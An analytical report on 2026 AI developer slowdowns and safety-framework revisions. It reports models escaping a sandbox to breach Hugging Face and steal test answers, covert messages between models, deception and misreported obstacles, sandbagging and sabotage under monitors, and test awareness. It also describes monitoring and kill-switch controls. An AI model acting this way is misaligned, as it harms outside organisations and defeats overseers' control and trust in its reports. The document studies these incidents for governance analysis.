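*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. More autonomy makes both faults more serious because people check each step less often.

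Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it feared what criminals would do with it, although it considered the model its best-behaved. OpenAI instead feared what GPT-6.1 Astra might do while working for an honest user. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections on September 3 even though that model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so ability alone had not been enough to stop a release. Filters and account checks can keep a hacking tool away from many attackers, but they are less useful against a model that causes trouble during ordinary work.

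In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the halt "great news" but asked for independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might leave the underlying fault in place.

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars with unreliable brakes. He noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought that governments should set enforceable limits, and doubted that talk of slowing down changed much. Jackson gave OpenAI credit but argued that no private company should have the final say on whether to sell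 its own dangerous product.

The main problem with using this case as evidence is that OpenAI's "bar" was unclear. According to Barez, the company did not publicly explain exactly what it meant by the two faults, so outsiders could not tell how badly the model had failed or whether OpenAI had set the bar before it saw the results.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to its programming tool that substantially reduced these omissions.

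The successor had therefore become better at staying within its instructions, but some of its reports to users were still less complete than its predecessor's. Failing to mention a missing file is a much smaller fault than lying, so OpenAI may well have applied a consistent standard. The test results also became harder to trust because, according to the system card Mowshowitz quoted, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when OpenAI was testing it.

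### Other reasons to withhold a model

Since GPT-2, sceptics have suspected that developers withhold models for publicity. Anthropic's April announcement gave them some reason to, because it included praise from partners and test scores showing that Mythos Preview beat every earlier model at programming. The company listed its shares seven months later.

Outside testers confirmed that the model was much better at hacking, and software maintainers repaired real flaws, which suggests the danger was not mostly advertising. Anthropic also adopted precautions that annoy customers, such as keeping their data and blocking harmless requests. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. These measures are good evidence of caution, because a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to take them.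 They don't rule out a commercial motive as well, since the same announcement can warn people and attract buyers.

Another possibility is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It had some difficulty meeting demand in June, when it planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. Mythos Preview cost participants two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5, which suggests it was expensive to run. Limiting it to about 50 organisations would have required far fewer chips than a general release.

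But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and the same price, so they probably cost about the same to run. Anthropic sold one to everyone and the other only to vetted partners, and a shortage of chips can't explain that difference. A shortage might still explain part of the decision in April, but Anthropic could also have rationed the model by charging more, without restricting what people used it for. Records of its spare capacity that spring and any launch plans from before the hacking results would help settle the question, but they would have to come from inside the company.

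Project Glasswing might also have been a favour to large companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and JPMorganChase could look for weaknesses in its systems before smaller banks had the same tool. However, these partners' software runs on a large share of the world's computers, so a company that cared only about security would have chosen many of the same partners. Anthropic also included the Linux Foundation and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. If Anthropic wanted Amazon's loyalty, the project did little to secure it, since Amazon's researchers produced the report that led to Fable 5's suspension.

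How the partners used the model would be better evidence about favouritism than who they were. Using it for ordinary product development would point to favouritism, and so would keeping exclusive access after Anthropic had ways to vet other applicants. The terms forbade ordinary product development, though only Anthropic and its partners can see the usage records. The October programme is public evidence against continued exclusive access.

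Two of Fable 5's filters, against distillation and against work on frontier AI, served Anthropic's interests more directly by making it harder for competitors to catch up. Anthropic argued that rivals might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. That may be true, but a company worried only about its market share would have installed the same filters.

These suspicions fit GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI gave no sign that it was short of computing power for the model, and there was no group of favoured partners. Admitting that a new model deceives people is also bad publicity. A simpler commercial explanation is that customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Waiting also cost OpenAI less because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks.

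Mythos Preview is therefore the better evidence for Sutskever's prediction. Most of the harm from a hacking tool would have fallen on people who were not Anthropic's customers, so the company had little reason to hold the model back for the sake of product quality.

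## Did capability, accidents or governments cause the 2026 slowdown?

A developer that withholds a finished model loses some sales. Slowing training also delays the models that would have come next. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI slowed training in the summer of 2026, the first time it had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

If OpenAI slowed down because its models had started to look dangerous, that is good evidence for Sutskever's prediction. But the slowdown may have had other causes. In the four weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had to admit that its models had hacked another company, a senator threatened action against developers that didn't slow down, and the White House was designing a review of new models.

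| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8–13 | OpenAI's models leave a test environment and break into Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces the training pause and new controls |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large training run it had held back |
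| September 1 | OpenAI announces that Astra has reached the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a stronger research prototype that it did not plan to release. Both models ran in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, although nobody had told them to. They also got into other services, four by Forlini's count.

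Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous attacker had been in its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the breach to July 8, but OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until July 19. Two days later, Altman acknowledged "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. The technical report describes models leaving each other messages on an internal system from May onwards. By May 26 some had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that models had taken control of an internal service. It shut the service down, spent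 two days on repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, one day before the events that led to the breach.

These weeks count against the idea that a developer becomes careful as soon as its models show dangerous abilities. OpenAI kept testing while some of its staff had evidence that the models could get around their barriers. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the messages between models meant. That is plausible in a large company, and it would mean that part of Sutskever's prediction could still be right, because the prediction is about people who feel the power of AI. But OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

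### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first halted research that let frontier models execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its research projects one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it does well, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. This training can make a model very persistent, and it often gives the model tools and access to other computers. On August 18, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. A significant number of other projects involving Astra or hacking also remained paused.

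OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any model-written code. It redesigned its networks so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. It removed vulnerable services that many projects had shared, reduced permissions for staff and software, and began using its own models to simulate attacks on its defences. It gave safety research priority in moving to the new environments.

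The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which read the model's written reasoning and examine the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the work if they cannot.

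If this works as designed, OpenAI could stop a model about an hour after the first sign of trouble. In July, it took 11 days to notice anything. The rule about false alarms may matter more than the speed, because OpenAI's tools raised an alarm in June and people decided to let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false. The rule does not cover behaviour that the detectors miss.

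OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% overhead, or about 20 extra chips for every 100 running monitored work. The overhead varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI also said the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the breach alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million, but there is no comparable estimate for the delays.

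Part of this spending made up for earlier neglect, since OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was unimpressed, telling Fortune that keeping close track of what AI agents do is "101 of agent monitoring".

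### Astra's release

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a different model from the two that had attacked Hugging Face. The next day, it said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also improved the encryption of Astra's weights and said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

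Further tests over the next three weeks removed most of the doubt. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and both attacks succeeded. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical threshold.

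OpenAI had already restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on August 28, after putting the new requirements in place. The restart came at most 38 days after the breach was disclosed. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

Astra reached the public on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning about its abilities. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following week. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Everyone else got a model whose safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

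OpenAI presented Astra as its best-behaved model so far. The company had built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach. The test gave models very hard tasks, along with decoy systems they could attack instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

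Less reassuringly, the same announcement reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI had to instruct the model to do these things, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, the results fit Pachocki's warning, three days later, that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. A drop in warnings from monitors is also harder to interpret when a model is better at avoiding them.

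The new controls remained after Astra went on sale. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, adds that several senior managers would review the argument and any of them could veto the training. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

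The Chinese article also said OpenAI had just paused training of its newest model. This may be a confused account of OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which Hale (2026) covered in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's precautions from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says OpenAI now trains its models in environments without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has gone online, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order research systems to stop producing model output, which should take no more than 35 seconds. These are OpenAI's own descriptions, so they are better evidence of what it decided to do than of how well the controls work.

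### Accident or capability?

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made the work more urgent. It also cited the early findings about Astra and rapid progress in its research. OpenAI had some reason to prefer this explanation, since planning ahead looks better than reacting to an accident.

The order of events suggests that the accident was the first cause of the slowdown. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the breach. At a security conference in the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". According to Axios, OpenAI staff spoke there before the announcement about Astra. The slowdown began before anyone had applied the Critical rule in the company's framework, so that rule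 cannot have started it.

The dates of the two-week training pause would help show what caused it, but OpenAI's August and September posts do not give them. The September post says only that the pause came after the breach and was meant to harden the training systems. If OpenAI began the pause when it disclosed the breach on July 21, the pause ended before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, but if it began in August, the Astra results may have contributed.

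Some of OpenAI's measures went beyond what the accident required. OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by fixing only its test environments, but it also paused the training of its next products, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, and applied its strictest security to Astra and to models built for hacking. These measures responded to the danger it had found in particular models. Its framework had already committed it to them, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI had become more worried.

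The two explanations also overlap, because the breach demonstrated the models' capability. Before July, OpenAI thought its sandbox would hold and did not consider the prototype dangerous enough to monitor. The breach made it obvious that both judgments were wrong. Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and a model that can break into well-protected systems is much more worrying if it might do so without being asked.

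Sutskever's mechanism therefore fits this case fairly well, though an accident seems to have produced the feeling of power. OpenAI had known for months that its models were becoming more capable, and had treated them as High in hacking capability since February. Its leaders became noticeably stricter after the models had a victim outside the company.

It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the breach. Its framework would probably still have required it to delay parts of Astra's development, but the company might have monitored other models less widely and kept shared services that it later found to be vulnerable. Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Mythos Preview show that a developer can add precautions for a capable model before a public accident.

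### Anthropic's case against pausing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. It found that several Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, in some cases as early as April. One model tried to access money without permission and put malicious code in a public software repository. Google and Meta also had incidents, and Axios reported in August that every major AI developer had recently disclosed some.

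Anthropic did not pause. On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might otherwise call for a pause.

The argument is reasonable in principle. A pause gives a company time to build protections, so a company that already has them gains less from stopping. OpenAI used much of its pause to extend monitoring and isolate its research systems. If Anthropic had already done this work, its decision to continue training might even have reflected better preparation.

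But Anthropic's own incidents weaken that defence, because good written safeguards are less reassuring when a developer has failed for months to notice what its models were doing. Its models had been inside other organisations' systems as early as April, and the company apparently did not know until OpenAI's admission in July prompted it to check.

The accidents also differed. Someone had mistakenly given Anthropic's models internet access during the tests, so the models did not break out of a sandbox. A company can correct a wrong setting in an afternoon. OpenAI's models defeated barriers that were supposed to work, so OpenAI had to redesign them, which takes longer. Anthropic could therefore have been as worried as OpenAI and still had less reason to stop.

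OpenAI's framework still required it to hold back a Critical model, while Anthropic had in February removed its promise to pause unilaterally. This fits the view that a written commitment can influence a company even when keeping it would hurt the company. The fit is imperfect, because OpenAI started slowing down before its finding about Astra.

Accidents alone don't explain the slowdown. Several developers had them, but Axios thought OpenAI might be the first to commit to slowing progress on one of its own models over cybersecurity. Capability alone doesn't explain it either, since Anthropic had built a model dangerous enough to withhold from the public and continued training more powerful ones. Only two companies can be compared in detail, which is too few to tell with much confidence which of the remaining differences mattered most.

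Both companies were more careful than their public disagreement might suggest. Each gave some models to selected partners first and delayed some releases, though neither stopped developing frontier AI. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than wait for a fixed period. By that test, OpenAI's short pause may have been long enough, and Anthropic may have been right not to pause. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what standard each company set and whether the company met it.

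### Governments and the law

The federal government was trying to set up a review of powerful models before their release. In the first week of August, officials briefed some companies on a voluntary plan that didn't yet specify who would examine the models or how long a review would take. The plan could have encouraged OpenAI to delay Astra's release, but it gave little reason to pause training.

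A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay Astra. This is useful evidence that the administration didn't demand the delay, since it would have had some reason to take credit if it had. But it doesn't rule out quieter pressure. In June, the government had effectively forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. After a public hacking incident, OpenAI could reasonably expect officials to intervene if it released a more dangerous model without visible precautions.

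Members of Congress proposed more drastic measures. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems. Just over a week before OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, according to TechSpot.

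Sanders's threat came too late to have started the slowdown, because OpenAI's staff had already described the slowdown at the security conference. The threat may have affected how the company presented the pause, or persuaded it to announce the pause at all. The two bills are harder to rule out as a cause. OpenAI later became able to stop model output within 35 seconds, which is close to what the Kill Switch Act would require. But that ability would also have been useful in July, and the bill had not become law.

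California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed, and the European Union's rules for powerful models were also in force. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices met these requirements. Neither law stopped the company from continuing its hacking tests after the warnings of May and June. The laws didn't become stricter in July, so they cannot easily explain why its behaviour changed then.

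They may still have made it harder for OpenAI to ignore its promises. The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its published framework. If OpenAI had announced that Astra might be Critical and carried on as usual, it would have invited a much stronger accusation. But it is uncertain how much legal force the Critical rule had. OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI could have argued that its promise to slow down was one of these practices.

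The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, came after OpenAI had restarted its large training run. Companies may have expected the accord, but it is much more likely to have affected whether they kept their precautions than whether they adopted them.

OpenAI itself began asking for more rules. In September, it promised to develop industry standards "with or without government support". In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require AI developers to secure their systems, citing the Hugging Face breach as a reason. This suggests OpenAI did not see regulation only as a threat. A company that has already paid for expensive precautions also benefits if its rivals have to pay for them.

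### Investors

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public that summer. OpenAI had a financial reason to show that it was in control, because a second breach could have frightened investors and exposed it to lawsuits. But delaying its best model also reduced its revenue and gave competitors time to catch up. Anthropic would have found it awkward to announce, a few months before its listing, that its models were too dangerous to keep training, but it also had more to lose from an accident because it claimed to be unusually safe.

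Investors gave both companies reasons to slow down and reasons to continue, so the planned share sales are poor evidence for any one explanation of the slowdown unless internal records show what executives discussed. Freedman, the head of Fathom, expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a company to affect how long the safety efforts lasted and how strong they were.

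By December, OpenAI was openly describing its pause as a competitive sacrifice. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wanted developers to agree on limits that none would exceed without showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested that the first check should be how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify where to set the limit or how a developer would pass the check.

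## Did written safety commitments become stronger or weaker?

When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, a rule it had written years earlier made it harder to continue as usual. Such a rule helps only if it is still in force when the company needs it, and companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. The two most important revisions came in April 2025, when OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its requirements if a rival was careless, and in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

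### How Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, compares the later wordings. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this general promise with a weaker one. If it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example with simpler measures that gave the same assurance. It still promised to pause training of any model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was ready, and to delete a model's weights as a last resort. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, no longer includes the promises to pause training or delete weights.

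Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has built, or will soon build, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a wide lead can be cautious with less risk of losing the race, so the remaining promise applies when Anthropic would find it easiest to be careful anyway.

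Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, governments and other companies would agree about the danger and act. But its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for asking others to act, and governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections it had planned for stronger models also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic feared that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research.

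*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic also argued that its old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the admission could trigger very costly protections or a pause. Anthropic did apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them, but it could afford those safeguards. It would have had a much stronger incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if the only alternative had been to pause.

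In place of the dropped promise, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress towards them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to proceed. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use, if those models add significant risk. Anthropic also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective protections if the costs are similar.

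Under the new outside review requirement, independent experts must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a model that meets the very high standard for "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. Anthropic said that none of its models required this review in February, though it was running trials. A third party also checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

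Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They believed a pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments to act, while a report in which Anthropic acknowledged high risk and then justified a release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

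They became more positive after studying the policy. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used an escape clause already in the policy, which would have tempted the company to argue that each extra risk was small. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it was better to drop the promise openly. The change weakened only promises about future protections and left current ones in place.

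This defence is convincing about honesty but less convincing about what Anthropic promised in exchange. Williams and Freund themselves suggested easy commitments that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Competition hardly prevents a company from promising a board vote, although it does make a pause hard to promise. Currently, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies partly on comparing its own risk with that of other developers.

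The timing also looks awkward, since February 24 was the day Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview. The old policy would probably not have stopped that model, because it set no formal threshold for hacking and only listed it as a capability under assessment. But version 3.0 removed that reference six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, which it considered too good at hacking to sell. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the policy and guessed that Anthropic no longer expected hacking to cause a catastrophe.

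### The missing definition of ASL-4

In its first policy, Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It reached ASL-3 in May 2025, but nine months later it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined", so critics accuse it of missing its deadline.

The accusation is partly right. A safety level needs to describe both a dangerous ability and the protections that ability calls for. Anthropic had described some dangerous abilities. For instance, it had a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. But Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined the protections required at ASL-4, either for deployment or for security.

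Anthropic says it could not specify safeguards for models several generations away. That was a good reason in 2023 but a weaker one in May 2025, when ASL-4 was the next level up. The promise was supposed to make the company specify the safeguards before it needed them. To its credit, Anthropic rejected the easy solution of defining ASL-4 so loosely that any model would comply.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also raised a threshold. The old policy required an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new version has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument, but no longer promises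 to write one itself. The old threshold might have become relevant before long, since Claude was soon writing most of the company's code, although writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

Anthropic changed the matching threshold in its separate compliance framework twice that summer. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic made the first change to "better reflect the underlying threat model", and the second aligned the document with a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers could not tell from either entry whether models would now reach the threshold earlier or later, and they could not compare the versions themselves because Anthropic had removed the earlier ones from its website.

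### OpenAI and careless rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If criminals can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm but still inconvenience its customers.

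OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to this permission. The company must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

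Anthropic already had a clause of this kind, and each version asked less of a rival's behaviour before it applied.

| Policy | What a rival would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Develop AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe seems imminent | Loosen its own restrictions if AI would help prevent the catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its own protections and press the US government to regulate |
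| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements under the conditions above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing | Treat the strongest protections as advice to the industry until others adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Public acknowledgement is OpenAI's most useful condition, because outsiders would at least know that the company had lowered its requirements. The condition that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's is weaker, because almost any safeguard satisfies it if the rival has none. OpenAI itself also decides whether the increase in risk is meaningful, and several developers could each conclude that their own contribution is small. Google DeepMind gave itself similar discretion in September 2025, when it allowed comparisons with competitors' models to influence its release decisions.

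The clause does not require OpenAI to relax anything, and OpenAI added safeguards for Astra even though competitors were close behind. But staff who want to release a model sooner can now cite a rival's carelessness internally as a reason to do so.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. The new framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that society as a whole had to deal with many of the problems. It said it would continue to restrict political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations.

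Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society needed to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI. He also pointed to the old framework's Critical threshold for persuasion, which described a model able to make almost anyone act on a belief contrary to their own interests. OpenAI's reasoning works well for political spam, which has so far done less damage than the company feared when it held back GPT-2, but less well for a model at that threshold, since someone who can persuade almost anybody could probably do severe harm.

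Both companies also gave nuclear and radiological weapons a lower priority. OpenAI explained that the necessary expertise is classified and the materials are hard to obtain, but it kept the subject as a research area. Anthropic removed the category from its policy without giving a reason.

Some of OpenAI's other changes made the framework stricter or clearer. OpenAI promised reports on how well its safeguards work, made AI self-improvement a separate category, and distinguished malicious users from models that cause harm on their own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes the new text as better than the old but too vague, especially about misbehaving models, and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

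OpenAI also weakened a promise that it had apparently not been keeping. Four days before it published its new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company was skipping the fine-tuning tests it had promised for newer models. The new framework mentions fine-tuning as a test method only as an example of what to do before releasing a model's weights. It does call for testing versions of a model that almost never refuse, which catches some of the same dangers. But a reader who compared OpenAI's practice only with the new framework would no longer see that the company was skipping tests it had promised.

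### Zhu's count of 710 commitments

To find out whether these two revisions were typical, Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu took each commitment in the older text and looked for a passage on the same matter in the newer text. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count.

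Zhu then classified each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or as a non-binding recommendation. A commitment with no predecessor is an addition. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

Microsoft weakened one of its commitments. It used to promise that every six months it would discuss how to improve its framework, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months.

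Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table shows how the revisions differed. Its last two columns give the share of all changes, including additions, that readers could not identify from the company's account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Unidentified, strict count | Unidentified, lenient count |
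|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
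| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

The 75% figure covers only changes to existing promises and excludes the 173 new ones. Counting every addition as a strengthening would reduce weakenings to about 48% of all changes, but that would be too generous to the companies, because a new sentence may commit them to very little, and a third of the additions come from Meta's revision alone. The study also gives every change the same weight, so Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as much as a dropped promise to pause. A few important changes in one direction could outweigh many small ones in the other.

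### What the companies told their readers

Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the company's changelog or announcement would have learned of each change. Eight of the 12 pairs, containing 392 material changes, came with such an account. Some accounts mention a group of commitments without saying how they changed. Microsoft's changelog, for example, refers to "adjusting the update cadence", which does not reveal that the discussions became less frequent. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes if such partial announcements are counted as failures, and 30% if they are not.

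Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, for example, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic fully announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate is 31% (27 of 86). Anthropic announced the end of the pause promise and explained that decision at length, but it did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2.

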